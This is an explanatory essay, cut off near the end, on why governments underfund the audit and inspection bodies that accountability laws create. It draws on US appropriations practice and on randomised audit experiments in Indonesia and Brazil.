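# Whether governments will fund the monitoring bodies that accountability regimes require

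## What monitoring bodies do and how they are paid

An accountability regime is a set of rules under which someone, usually an official or a company, must answer for their conduct, with checks on compliance and penalties for breaches. Monitoring bodies are the organisations that check compliance, through audits, inspections, evaluations or investigations. A law normally creates such a body and gives it a mandate, meaning its duties and powers. Funding for the mandate is decided separately, often in a different year and by different people, and is sometimes not provided.

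Suppose a country passes a law on the safe storage of chemicals and sets up an inspectorate to apply it. The inspectors may enter any site without notice, copy any document and ask a court for fines of up to $10 million. The country has 400 sites, but the budget pays for only two inspectors and someone to run the office. Each inspector can properly inspect ten sites a year, so a given site can expect a visit about once in twenty years. A site manager who knows the inspectorate's budget has little reason to fear it, despite its legal powers.

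### The chain from mandate to sanction

For a rule to change anyone's behaviour, six things have to hold:

1. **Mandate.** The law gives a body the duty to look and the power to do so.
2. **Money.** The body has a budget, and the cash arrives in time to spend.
3. **Staff.** It can hire people who understand what they are looking at. Auditors without expertise end up relying on the audited organisation to explain its own books.
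4. **Access to information.** Staff can get at the documents, sites, systems and witnesses they need.
5. **Detection.** They look often enough, and closely enough, to find breaches.
6. **Sanction.** Someone with the power to act on a finding does so, whether by a fine, a prosecution, an order to stop or a dismissal.

The chance that a site in breach is fined is the product of the chances at each of these steps. Suppose the invented inspectorate has a 5% chance of inspecting a site in a given year, an inspection catches an existing breach half the time, and the courts fine one proven breach in five. The chance of a fine that year is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5%. With the maximum fine of $10 million, the expected cost is $50,000 a year, and an owner who cares only about money will break the rule whenever doing so saves more than that. Parliament could double the expected cost by doubling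 the fine, at no charge to the treasury, or by paying for two more inspectors. But if any of the three chances is zero, because the courts never act or the inspectors can never get into the site, the expected cost is zero whatever the size of the fine.

Most of the same links appear in INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), the standard that the international organisation of public auditors set for its members. (An SAI, or supreme audit institution, is a country's highest public auditor, such as a court of accounts or an auditor general.) The declaration's eight principles include a sufficiently broad mandate, unrestricted access to information, effective follow-up of recommendations and appropriate resources. The IMF's *Independent Supreme Audit Institutions Promoting Fiscal Transparency* (2023) treats the eight as a set because an auditor with a broad mandate may lack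 the money to carry it out, and publishing reports may do little if nobody follows them up.

Workplace safety in the United States shows how a small budget limits detection. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has long had the power to inspect and to fine. *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (Gaulin, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, counts 1,651 inspectors for 12 million workplaces, or roughly 7,300 workplaces per inspector. Of these inspectors, 618 are federal and the rest work for the states. At current staffing, the federal agency would need 191 years to visit each workplace under its jurisdiction once. The AFL-CIO campaigns for more inspectors, and its average overstates the gap for dangerous plants if inspectors go to those first. But inspectors would still rarely reach ordinary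 employers, however they chose their targets.

Accountability can also fail after the monitoring body has done its job well. Most public auditors cannot punish anyone and depend on parliament, ministries and courts to act on their findings. U4's *Auditing and financial control*, a guide from an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, concludes that auditors will therefore be no more effective than the country's democratic checks and balances. Some countries try to address this by law. In Colombia, an audited public body must write an improvement plan with deadlines and file progress reports, which the national auditor verifies. This requirement is weaker than a penalty, but it obliges the body to respond to the audit.

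### Four kinds of monitoring body

An auditor checks records against a standard, mostly after the event. U4's *The role of supreme audit institutions in fighting corruption* describes three kinds of public audit. A financial audit checks whether the accounts are accurate, a compliance audit whether the transactions were legal, and a performance audit whether the money achieved its purpose. Because auditors work from documents, they can miss a cash bribe, which may leave none. What they can do with a finding varies by country. In France and many of its former colonies, the auditor is a court whose judges can penalise officials directly. Under the British model, an auditor general reports to a parliamentary committee, which questions the ministry and makes recommendations.

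An inspector examines something directly, such as a boiler, a kitchen or a mine, and checks it against the rules. An evaluator does similar work but tests what a product can do and how it might fail, sometimes before any binding rule applies to it. The two government bodies that test advanced AI are evaluators in this sense. They are CAISI, the evaluation centre in the US Commerce Department, and AISI, the UK AI Security Institute.

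An incident investigator works backwards from an accident to its causes. The US Chemical Safety Board, for example, has about 40 staff, half of them investigators, and selects several major chemical accidents a year to investigate, according to its *CSB Fact Sheet*. The investigators interview workers and managers, test samples and equipment, and publish a report with recommendations to companies, trade associations, unions or other agencies. Staff then track each recommendation until the board votes to close it. The board issues no fines, assigns no blame and writes no regulations. The usual argument for these limits is that witnesses talk more freely to someone who cannot punish them. The wider group of incident bodies also includes organisations that only collect reports of accidents and near misses.

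Enforcement agencies impose penalties or ask a court to do so. They include police, prosecutors, anti-corruption agencies, and regulators that can fine or close a business. Their evidence has to survive a legal challenge, so they need lawyers as well as inspectors. Many organisations do more than one of these jobs (OSHA both inspects and fines), but when separate bodies do them, one has to pass the case to the next. Hungary's State Audit Office gives well-documented evidence of corruption to the police or prosecutors, and by 2008 this had led to criminal proceedings in 74 cases. If a government funds its auditors but severely underfunds its prosecutors, few of the auditors' findings will lead to convictions.

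### How public money reaches a monitoring body

The gap between mandate and money is clearest in the United States, because Congress handles them in separate laws. An authorization creates a programme or agency, or permits spending up to a set amount. An appropriation, usually annual, provides the money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a guide from Congress's research service, traces the division to the 1830s, when policy disputes were delaying spending bills and the House of Representatives adopted a rule to keep policy out of them.

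Since the 1920s, many laws have said that a certain amount is "authorized to be appropriated". In practice this works as a ceiling and a recommendation, although press reports often treat it as funding. Congress may later provide less, or nothing, even where the law says "not less than". An agency without an appropriation for an activity generally cannot pay for it out of money meant for something else. As Saturno explains, a mere failure to provide enough money does not repeal the agency's legal duties, so one law can require it to enforce rules that another law has not given it the means to enforce. Congress sometimes denies money for a particular activity on purpose, to stop an agency from doing what an earlier statute requires.

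Congress can also appropriate money without a current authorization. The Congressional Budget Office found that $461 billion of appropriations for 2022 went to purposes whose authorizations of appropriations, 422 in all, had expired.

Congress authorized the Chemical Safety Board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 but did not fund it until 1998. The law gave the board an unusually strong guarantee of independence, providing that no other agency or executive official may direct its work, but without funding the board could not operate for some seven years.

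After a legislature appropriates money, the executive still has to release it. In the United States, the White House budget office parcels out most federal agencies' money over the year, often by quarter. In many other countries, the finance ministry controls the flow of cash. A monitoring body that receives its full budget in the eleventh month can't make full use of it, because it can't hire and train inspectors in four weeks.

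Congress often passes the appropriation late. If the fiscal year begins on October 1 without one, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, mostly at last year's funding levels. If it passes neither, the agencies affected may have to shut down. The usual formula multiplies the previous year's amount by the fraction of the year that the resolution covers, so an agency that had $10 million last year gets $2 million for 73 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025), Congress has used at least one in all but three of the 49 fiscal years since 1977, and from 1998 to 2025 they lasted 118 days on average before the year's appropriations were complete. In fiscal 2025, a continuing resolution covered the whole year.

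A continuing resolution is a nuisance for an established agency but can be much worse for a new one, because it typically forbids agencies to start activities that had no funding the year before. A monitoring body that Congress created in the summer has no funding from the previous year on which to base its budget. It has to wait for a regular appropriation unless it can draw on leftover money from earlier years or Congress writes in an exception, called an "anomaly".

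Monitoring can be funded without annual appropriations. A levy funds a regulator through a compulsory charge on the industry it regulates. A regulator can also charge a user fee for a specific service, such as reviewing an application. Or the audited party can hire and pay its own auditor, as companies do for their annual accounts.

### Why a government's auditor depends on the government

How much a monitoring body can do with its money depends partly on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including collecting taxes, gathering information and enforcing rules. Monitoring depends on all three, because taxes pay the auditor, the auditor needs accounts that others have kept, and courts enforce its findings. Estonia puts all its public bodies on one chart of accounts and one central reporting system, so its national auditor can concentrate on auditing. The OECD's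 *How other actors shape the independence of supreme audit institutions* reports that, according to officials and auditors elsewhere, ministries do not always do their share of the bookkeeping and internal control, and others then expect the auditor to make up for it.

Even a capable state has a conflict of interest when it funds its own auditor. The executive proposes the auditor's budget, and the auditor examines the spending of that executive's ministries. The finance ministry, which is itself subject to audit, commonly has a central role in the process. A chemical company, by contrast, may lobby against its inspectorate's budget but does not draft it. Under INTOSAI's eighth principle, the executive should not control or direct access to the auditor's resources.

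The OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* summarises a 2023 survey of 166 such institutions. It reports that 74% had to submit their budgets through the finance ministry, while only 20% sent them straight to the legislature. Once the money was allocated, 41% had full autonomy over how to spend it. The survey also suggests that interference is most common in the budget process. Ten per cent of heads of audit institutions reported undue interference in their work, and 15% of institutions reported severe interference in the choice of what to audit, but 44% reported severe interference in the budget process, including cuts and late release of funds. These are the auditors' own accounts, and some may have mistaken a general budget cut for retaliation. The pattern is still plausible, because a government can attribute a smaller budget to the state of the public finances,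 whereas an order to drop an audit would cause a scandal if it leaked.

Sending an auditor's budget straight to the legislature helps, though the governing party often holds the majority there too. The auditor cannot set its own budget, because it also spends public money and has to account for it. Some other part of the state must therefore decide the amount, and no part is wholly disinterested.

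That leaves two questions. One is why governments so often withhold money from monitoring bodies whose mandates they wrote, including bodies that might recover more than they cost. The other is whether governments will also withhold money from the bodies now meant to test advanced AI, enforce AI laws and investigate AI accidents.

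## What audits do to corruption and what they cost

Governments should fund audits only if they reduce theft. They may not in a country where many officials steal, because the auditors may take bribes too. Economists have tested whether audits reduce theft through randomised experiments, mainly in Indonesia and Brazil.

### The deterrence condition

The usual argument for auditing comes from the economics of crime. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, traces it back at least to a 1974 article by Gary Becker and George Stigler, and the idea is that the right combination of monitoring and punishment can control corruption. As with the invented chemicals inspectorate, what counts is the expected loss: an official who could steal an amount *g* will leave the money alone if

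*d* × *s* × *F* > *g*

where *d* is the probability that someone detects the theft, *s* is the probability that a sanction follows detection, and *F* is everything the official then loses, including any money he has to give back.

Suppose an official on a road project could steal $500. Auditors visit 4% of projects and spot a theft half the time, so the probability of detection, *d*, is 0.02. One detected theft in four leads to a sanction, which costs the official $8,000. His expected loss is 0.02 × 0.25 × $8,000, or $40, which is less than he gains, so he steals. If auditors visit every project, *d* rises to 0.5 and his expected loss to $1,000, so he doesn't. But if the authorities sanction only one detected theft in twenty, his expected loss is $200 even when every project is audited, and he steals. More auditing therefore deters more theft where sanctions are likely, but may have almost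 no effect otherwise.

The condition doesn't account for dishonest auditors. An official who can bribe the auditor for $100 faces an expected loss of about $100, however severe the law. More audits would then move money from one official to another without reducing the amount stolen. Theory can't settle how common this is, which is one reason Olken ran an experiment.

### A trial on village roads in Java

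A national programme in Indonesia, financed by a World Bank loan, gave villages grants for small projects. Villages most often used the grants to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than an average village's ordinary annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and built the road without contractors. The government's audit agency inspected about 4% of the projects.

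Olken studied 608 villages in East and Central Java that were each about to build a road. A computer randomly selected 283 of them, where officials learned that their project would definitely be audited. The other 325 kept the 4% risk of an audit. The announcement came after the budget was final but before anyone had bought materials, so it could not affect the choice or design of the road.

The threat of an audit works only if people believe it. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2005) describes how the audit agency followed the announcement with a letter to each village, then audited one village in each subdistrict during construction. The auditors presented their findings at an open village meeting, in front of the officials' neighbours and voters.

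Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. After construction, he sent his own engineers to dig ten holes in each road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices from suppliers and asked workers what the project had paid them. "Missing" spending is the difference between the cost the village reported and the cost estimated from these data. Some material always blows off a truck or sinks into the ground, so Olken also had four short test roads built, with every load measured on arrival, to find out how much disappears when nobody steals. The estimated level of missing spending still depends on the allowances made for these losses, but the comparison between the two groups of villages depends on them much less.

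In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7% of spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2% in audited villages. If audits had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large, 8.5 percentage points, about 6% of the time. When culverts, retaining walls and other side works are included, the gap was 9.1 points, which chance would produce about 3% of the time. In one analysis that allows for differences between districts, the fall for roads alone was only 4.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance, though the estimate with side works was still 9 points. Olken summarises the effect as a fall of about eight points, or some 30% of the amount missing without the guaranteed audit.

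The reduction in theft seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, and villages that had already received an early visit did no better than villages still waiting for theirs. Prices in the accounts were close to market prices in both groups. Officials had been stealing by billing for materials and labour that never went into the road, and the audits reduced this kind of theft.

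Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, because the auditors had enough evidence to prosecute in very few cases, if any. They were not simply corrupt or incompetent, since villages they rated better for administration also had less missing spending on the engineers' measure. They reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural: half the villages had not kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, 38% had not followed the tendering rules, and 17% lacked some receipts. A missing receipt is grounds for suspicion but not enough for a conviction. The experiment therefore raised the chance of an audit to 100% but left *s* in the deterrence condition low.

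Officials could more plausibly fear losing an election. The audits had a much larger effect where the village head faced one within two years, and Olken's estimates imply that missing spending there would drop to about 6%. That figure is rough because it comes from splitting the sample, and the difference between the two kinds of village is only weakly significant. The direction of the difference is consistent with this fear, since a village head with an election coming has more to lose from a bad report read out in public.

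Officials may also have replaced some of the theft with jobs for their relatives. The auditors checked accounts and inspected the road, but they did not ask who had been hired. Only about 30% of households had any paid work on the project. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get such work than in other villages, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. Olken leans towards favouritism as the explanation, partly because workers with many other social ties gained no similar advantage, but he does not rule out that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to build a better road.

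Olken tested a cheaper alternative in the same villages. Before the meetings where the project team had to account for its spending, some villages received 300 or 500 written invitations, and others received invitations with an anonymous comment form. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 points, but materials made up most of the cost, and theft of materials did not fall. Labourers who attend a meeting may recover their own wages, whereas a thicker layer of gravel benefits everyone, including those who stayed at home. The comment forms reduced missing spending when schools handed them out but had no effect when neighbourhood heads did, apparently because the heads gave them to people who liked the project.

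### The cost-benefit table

Olken then estimated what the audits were worth. The published figures per village, in US dollars, are these:

| Item | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---:|---|
| Cost of the audit | −335 | Auditors' salaries and other direct costs |
| Cost of raising the tax | −134 | Economic activity lost to taxation, at 40 cents per dollar raised |
| Villagers' time | −31 | Extra hours in meetings, at local wages |
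| Materials no longer stolen | −367 | Loss to the officials who would have taken them |
| Wages no longer stolen | −102 | Loss to the same officials |
| Better road | +1,165 | Value over time of the extra materials |
| Wages paid | +86 | Gain to workers |
| Other spending | −37 | Small fall in the remaining items |
| **Net benefit** | **+245** | |

The published total therefore matches the "approximately $250" in the text of both the working paper and the article. Olken also calculated the net benefit with more weight on gains for poorer people. The published table lists this as $508, but its subtotals add up to $533, the figure in the working paper.

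Olken counts a thief's loss as a cost because the official would have spent the money on something he valued, and an accounting of everyone's welfare includes his. Olken regards this as the cautious choice. A reader who gives stolen money no value in the thief's hands can delete those two lines, which raises the net benefit to about $713.

The net benefit depends more on the value of the road. Olken assumes that stealing 1% of the materials shortens the road's life by a tenth of a year. He combines this with an earlier evaluation of what these roads were worth to villages, and calculates that each extra dollar of materials is worth $3.41. If the true value were below about $2.70, with everything else in the table unchanged, there would be no net benefit. The assumption about the road's life came from conversations with the programme's engineers, and when Olken published, the roads were too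 new for anyone to have observed how long they would last.

A simpler comparison avoids that assumption: the audits reduced theft by $468 per village and cost $335, or $366 counting the villagers' time. They still pay for themselves, by a smaller margin, but only for the country as a whole. The treasury spent the $335 and got no money back, because villages that stole less kept their grants and built better roads.

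Auditing every project may not be the best value. The cost rises roughly in line with the number of visits, while much of the deterrent effect might come from the first increases in risk. Olken suggests that an audit probability of 50%, or even 25%, might achieve most of the benefit, but his experiment compared only 4% with 100%. For the invitations, the working paper estimates a cost of $46 per village and a net loss of about $41, since recovering stolen wages mostly moves money from village leaders to workers.

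### Brazil's audits by lottery

Brazil tried random audits on a national scale. In 2003 the federal government created an audit office, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), to check how municipalities spent the federal money that paid for much of their schooling, health care and sanitation. The CGU picked municipalities by public lottery, using the machinery of the national money lottery. After a small start it drew about 60 every two to four months. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities and examined more than R$22 billion of federal funds, according to Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*

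When the lottery picked a municipality, the CGU collected the records of federal transfers from the previous three or four years and randomly chose which projects to inspect. A team of 10 to 15 auditors then spent a week or two there, going through the accounts and checking that buildings existed and services reached people. The mayor had five working days to comment on their report. The CGU then published the final version online and sent it to prosecutors, the federal police and the local legislature, among others. In Chaval, in the state of Ceará, auditors arrived with 25 inspection orders, one of them about school buses. They found that a representative of the mayor had withdrawn R$1,200 by cheque without showing what he spent it on, and that the firm and the sum in the transport contract differed from those in the original proposal.

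The auditors were difficult to bribe. They won their jobs through competitive examinations, earned good salaries from the federal government and worked in teams, and mayors could not know in advance that they were coming. An auditor could still be corrupt, but these conditions made a corrupt auditor much less useful to a mayor.

Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan showed in 2008 that when an audit report came out before an election, voters tended to punish mayors with bad findings and reward those with good ones. Voters can impose this sanction without a judge, but not on a mayor who has reached the two-term limit. In a later study, Ferraz and Finan found considerably more corruption among second-term mayors than among those who could still run again.

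With Eric Avis, they then studied what happens after an audit. Because the lottery could pick the same municipality twice, chance determined which municipalities in each round the CGU had audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in those audited before. In municipalities with local media, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by a further 7.5%, presumably because mayors read or heard about the audits nearby. An audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police operation or the conviction of a mayor, by 20%.

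The 8% refers to the number of moderate and severe irregularities that auditors found, not an amount of money. To estimate the effect in money, Avis and colleagues use average federal transfers of R$15 million a year and a sample of reports in which 30% of the audited funds had been diverted. Including the effect on neighbours, they estimate that corruption falls by R$567,135 per municipality per year. This assumes that the amount stolen falls in proportion to the number of irregularities, which would be wrong if mayors stopped committing small thefts but continued committing large ones.

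Avis and colleagues also used a mathematical model, in which a mayor weighs stolen money against re-election and other risks, to estimate why corruption fell. They attribute 94% of the reduction to penalties other than losing votes, such as prosecution or a ruined reputation. In their simulations, raising those penalties by 5% cuts corruption by about 20%. Raising the chance that voters learn of corruption by 5 percentage points cuts it by 9% among first-term mayors and 1% among second-term ones. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the rise in legal action is independent evidence for them. Brazilian courts convicted fewer than 50 mayors of misconduct in 2004 and more than 400 in 2009.

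This is compatible with the evidence from Java, where an approaching election seemed to matter so much, because in both places the audit worked through whatever sanction was available. Brazilian mayors had reason to fear the federal police. Javanese village officials had little to fear from prosecutors, so rejection by voters was one of the few serious penalties they faced.

### Where a higher audit risk changed nothing

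An experiment that the CGU helped design shows more clearly where audits fail. For *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Litschig and Zamboni (2018) worked with the agency to select 120 municipalities at random in May 2009. The mayors received a letter warning that the CGU would audit 30 of the 120 a year later, a risk of 25%, compared with about 5% elsewhere in Brazil over the same year. The auditors later examined purchasing, health care and cash benefits in the same municipalities, so differences among the three could not come from the country, the auditors or the size of the threat.

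The threat of an audit reduced corruption in purchasing. Where the risk of an audit was 5%, about 18% of audited money was involved in corruption, and the higher risk cut this by about 10 percentage points. The share of individual purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 points, from 32%. Nearly all of the improvement came in purchases where officials could limit who was allowed to bid, for example by inviting chosen firms. Open auctions were less corrupt to begin with, and the higher risk made no clear difference to them.

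Health care was poor, and a fivefold increase in audit risk did not detectably change it. About half of the families interviewed said that community health workers visited less often than the required once a month. Some 22% reported that a doctor had not attended to them at the health post when they needed one, and 63% said the post was not usually open during its official hours. The estimates are imprecise. For monthly visits, the data are consistent with an improvement or a deterioration of up to 21 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. But it found no sign of an effect comparable to the change in purchasing.

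Litschig and Zamboni explain the contrast by the size and likelihood of the sanction. An official who rigs a tender can go to prison, pay a fine and lose his job. The law also requires him to document every step of the purchase, so an auditor can collect evidence that stands up in court. A nurse who skips work risks at most her job, and an auditor who arrives months later cannot tell who is right if families say the health post was closed and staff say it was open. Because both *s* and *F* are small in her case, the expected sanction stays small even when *d* rises.

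Audits did not reduce fraud in the cash benefit programme, Bolsa Família, either, in this case because there was little fraud to deter. About 14% of households received an amount that did not fit their income, and only around 5% had a family that differed from the register. Neighbours and local administrators can see how many children a family has, so anyone who cheated already ran a fair risk of being caught without a federal audit.

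The purchasing result could have other explanations. Officials may have become better at hiding corruption, which the study might have missed because it relied on the auditors' own findings rather than checks by independent engineers. But the improvement also appears when Litschig and Zamboni count only irregularities that are hard to conceal, such as using an invitation-only tender for a contract too large for one. Officials may also have shifted their stealing to state or local money, which the CGU did not audit. Municipal spending patterns show no sign of such a shift, but nobody audited those funds to check.

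### What the Brazilian experiment cost

Each audit cost about $50,000, which covered ten auditors and two cars for two weeks in the field. Raising the risk of an audit in 120 municipalities took 24 extra audits, or $1.2 million. Litschig and Zamboni compare this cost with a reduction of roughly $0.5 million per municipality in the money involved in corruption, or $60 million in all.

Not all the money "involved" in corruption is stolen. A rigged tender may still produce a school, at a somewhat inflated price. Where auditors stated the amount affected, it averaged about 40% of the sum they were investigating. Litschig and Zamboni cautiously assume that only 10% of the $60 million was lost, which gives a saving of $6 million and a net benefit of $4.8 million. The extra audits would break even if only 2% were lost. The calculation leaves out the cost of the police, prosecutors and courts, although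 the threat of an audit would have been much weaker without them, and it cannot account for any corruption that moved elsewhere.

The ratio of benefits to costs is far higher in Brazil than in Java, partly because each audit covered much more money. The average was about R$12 million ($5 million at the study's exchange rate), compared with a village grant of less than $9,000 in Java. The CGU also warned 120 mayors but had to pay for only 30 audits, whereas Olken's auditors visited every village they had warned.

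Audits can pay for themselves where findings have consequences, but the evidence for this comes from construction and purchasing, where auditors can dig up a road or read a file. The same federal teams also inspected health posts in Brazil, but nothing measurable changed there. A government whose courts and voters ignore audit reports could copy Brazil's audit lottery exactly and get much less for its money.

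### How long the effect lasts

The clearest warning that an audit's effect may not last comes from Puerto Rico. The government audits municipalities there on a timetable known in advance, so some audits are published just before an election and others just after. Gustavo Bobonis, Luis Cámara and Rainer Schwabe compared the two groups of municipalities in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (2016). As Litschig and Zamboni summarise the results, an audit shortly before an election reduced corruption by about 67% in the short run. By later audits the two groups were equally corrupt. Politicians apparently behaved better when they knew that voters were about to see the accounts. They did not steal more than the others afterwards, so the short-run gain was not cancelled out.

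In Brazil, by contrast, the effect was still visible when auditors returned. One plausible reason is that the lottery could select a municipality again in any draw, except during a short exemption after each audit. The chance of selection in each draw averaged only about 1.3%, but mayors who had seen the auditors at work, or watched the police arrest a colleague, may have taken that risk more seriously. The two studies also measure different things, because the Puerto Rico study compares places audited at different times, whereas Avis and colleagues compare previously audited places with places that had not been audited.

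Other programmes became less effective for reasons that had little to do with elections. When the city of Buenos Aires began to monitor what its hospitals paid for basic supplies, prices fell by about 15%, but nine months into the crackdown they were only about 10% lower than before it. In India, a scheme to record whether nurses turned up for work reduced absence at first, but after eighteen months it had no effect because the administrators who ran it had undermined it.

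Olken saw a similar danger in his own results. Auditors visited the villages in his study once or twice. Over many years, officials and auditors would get to know each other, and bribes would become easier to arrange. This is a reason to rotate auditors or to combine fewer audits with heavier penalties. Litschig and Zamboni likewise decline to recommend permanently raising audit risk across Brazil based on the effects of a one-year increase, since officials might learn to work around it. In both experiments the deterrent was the expectation of a future audit, and a government can maintain that expectation only by continuing to pay for audits, including in years when the auditors find little.

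## Why politicians decline to fund monitoring that would pay for itself

Olken's audits in Java stopped about $1.40 of theft for every dollar they cost, and the Brazilian ones seem to have done much better. Those figures include the gains to everyone, but a minister who sets an auditor's budget weighs mainly what affects her. The spending appears this year under her name, while the gains go to people who may never hear of the audit, some of them after she has left office. She can therefore understand the evidence and still refuse to fund the audits.

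### The budget-setter's inequality

Take a politician who cares only about staying in power. She will fund a monitoring body only if

*B* × *v* × *h* > *C* + *E*

where *B* is the benefit to the public, *v* is the share of it that voters credit to the incumbent, and *h* is the chance that she still holds office when the benefit shows. On the other side, *C* is the budget cost and *E* is the expected harm to her if the monitors expose her own side.

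In a hypothetical example, an audit programme costs $10 million and brings $15 million in benefits. Voters credit the incumbent with 40% of the benefits, and she has a 50% chance of still being in office when they arrive. The programme is therefore worth $3 million to her ($15 million × 0.4 × 0.5), which is less than it costs, so she declines to fund it even if nobody in her party has anything to hide. For her to fund it, the benefits would have to exceed five times the cost, or six times if she also expects $2 million worth of harm from exposure.

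The inequality is crude. Some politicians act on conscience, and a politician doesn't necessarily lose a full dollar's worth of support for each dollar she budgets for monitoring. If she could earn only 50 cents of credit per dollar by spending the money elsewhere, her loss falls to $5 million, which is still more than $3 million.

A politician who declines to fund a monitoring body may well vote for the law that creates it. The law costs almost nothing, she gets credit when it is signed, while she is still in office, and a body without staff exposes nobody. Political scientists call this symbolic legislation, an idea usually traced to Murray Edelman's *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), which argued that a statute can reassure the public while the regulated industry keeps what it had. But an unfunded mandate doesn't prove that legislators intended this. The Chemical Safety Board spent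 seven years without money, and outsiders can't tell from that alone whether Congress was cynical or merely had other priorities.

### How much credit voters give for prevention

The best evidence on *v* comes from natural disasters rather than audits. A government can spend before a flood, on levees and training, or afterwards, on payments to victims. Like monitoring, spending beforehand succeeds when the harm it is meant to prevent doesn't happen.

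*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined federal disaster spending and presidential election results in 3,141 American counties across the five elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings. The president's party gained votes where relief spending rose. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, and on average it took roughly $27,000 of relief to win one more vote. Spending on preparedness won no detectable votes.

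By one estimate, spending 1% more on disaster preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. That means $6.7 million of spending avoided some $49 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar. Including benefits in later cycles, after allowing for interest and depreciation, raises the return to about $15 per dollar. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness.

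The $15 is an average, and the next levee would presumably prevent less damage than those already built. Even so, presidents must have stood to gain little credit for preparedness. With a 40% credit share and an even chance of being in office, a president would value a dollar that prevents $15 of damage at $3, and ought to have funded preparedness eagerly. At the same chance of being in office, the credit share has to fall below about 13% before neglecting preparedness becomes the better electoral choice.

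Healy and Malhotra looked for the reason voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. The clearest pattern was that relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals. Clearing debris for a whole town had no detectable effect. Voters don't seem to have had short memories, because relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over the previous three years. Nor were they just unsure which president to thank, because preparedness projects that began and ended within a single term won no votes either. The preference for direct payments is discouraging for auditors, since an honest road contract benefits everyone who uses the road without paying any of them directly.

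Voters do seem to support disaster prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would put relief first. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. The electoral reward for increasing prevention was 3.3 times the reward for increasing relief. In state referendums between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the 11 disaster prevention measures (82%) that legislatures put to them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to them over a similar period.

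Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters don't hear about prevention, whereas relief follows an event already in the news. Politicians may then mistake voters' silence about prevention for a lack of interest. In one study they cite, state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Michael Bechtel's research, described in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), also attributes opposition to preparedness to missing or mistaken information about its advantages.

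People may express stronger principles in surveys than they act on when they vote. Boas, Hidalgo and Melo (2019), in *Norms versus Action*, found that Brazilian voters strongly punished corrupt mayors in hypothetical scenarios but not in practice. The referendums are harder to dismiss because they are real votes, but they ask about prevention specifically, while in an ordinary election it is one issue among many. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, since voters can want prevention and still give an incumbent almost no credit for it.

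Voters may also doubt that preparedness will work. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) reports an experiment in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year. Villagers chose between imaginary parliamentary candidates whose flood policies varied at random. They rewarded attempts at relief more than attempts at preparedness. But when they learned whether an attempt had succeeded, they valued effective preparedness about as much as effective relief. People who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed also seemed to become more willing to reward it.

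In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) use a mathematical model to reach a bleaker conclusion. Voters in the model are fully rational and know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more. Hartmann's explanation is that politicians know better than voters whether a project is necessary, and a corrupt politician can profit from an unnecessary one.

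Suppose one politician in five is corrupt and a town needs a dam half the time. Honest politicians build it only when it is needed, while corrupt ones always build it. A voter who sees a dam going up should raise her estimate that the incumbent is corrupt from 20% to 33%. An honest incumbent may therefore decline to build a dam the town needs. How far this applies to monitoring is uncertain. An audit office offers much less to steal than a dam, but the opposition can always claim that the government wants inspectors in order to harass its enemies.

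Audits also have an advantage over levees because they produce findings that newspapers can print, but the stories are usually about the thief rather than the politician who funded the audit. *Government Audits* (Cuneo, Leder-Luis and Vannutelli, 2023), a review of the research with a new study of American cities, reports that timely publication of audits has had serious electoral consequences in Mexico and South Africa, as it did in Brazil. This raises *E* for any politician whose own side might appear in the report. In Brazil the federal government paid for the audits and mayors suffered the electoral consequences, which presumably made the federal government more willing to fund them. A cabinet that funds audits of its own ministries bears both the expense and the electoral risk.

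### Building something a rival may inherit

The chance of holding office, *h*, matters for another reason: a successor may use the institution against the people who built it.

*The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) models this problem for taxation and law. Two groups compete for power, and the one in office decides how much to invest in the state's ability to tax and enforce the law. The investment only becomes useful in the next period, when the other group may be in charge. For example, the incumbents could spend $20 million on tax machinery that will let whoever rules next take $100 million from the other side. If they have an 80% chance of staying in power, their expected gain before the building cost is 0.8 × $100 million − 0.2 × $100 million = $60 million, so they build it. If the chance is 55%, the expected gain is only $10 million, which is less than the cost,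 so they don't.

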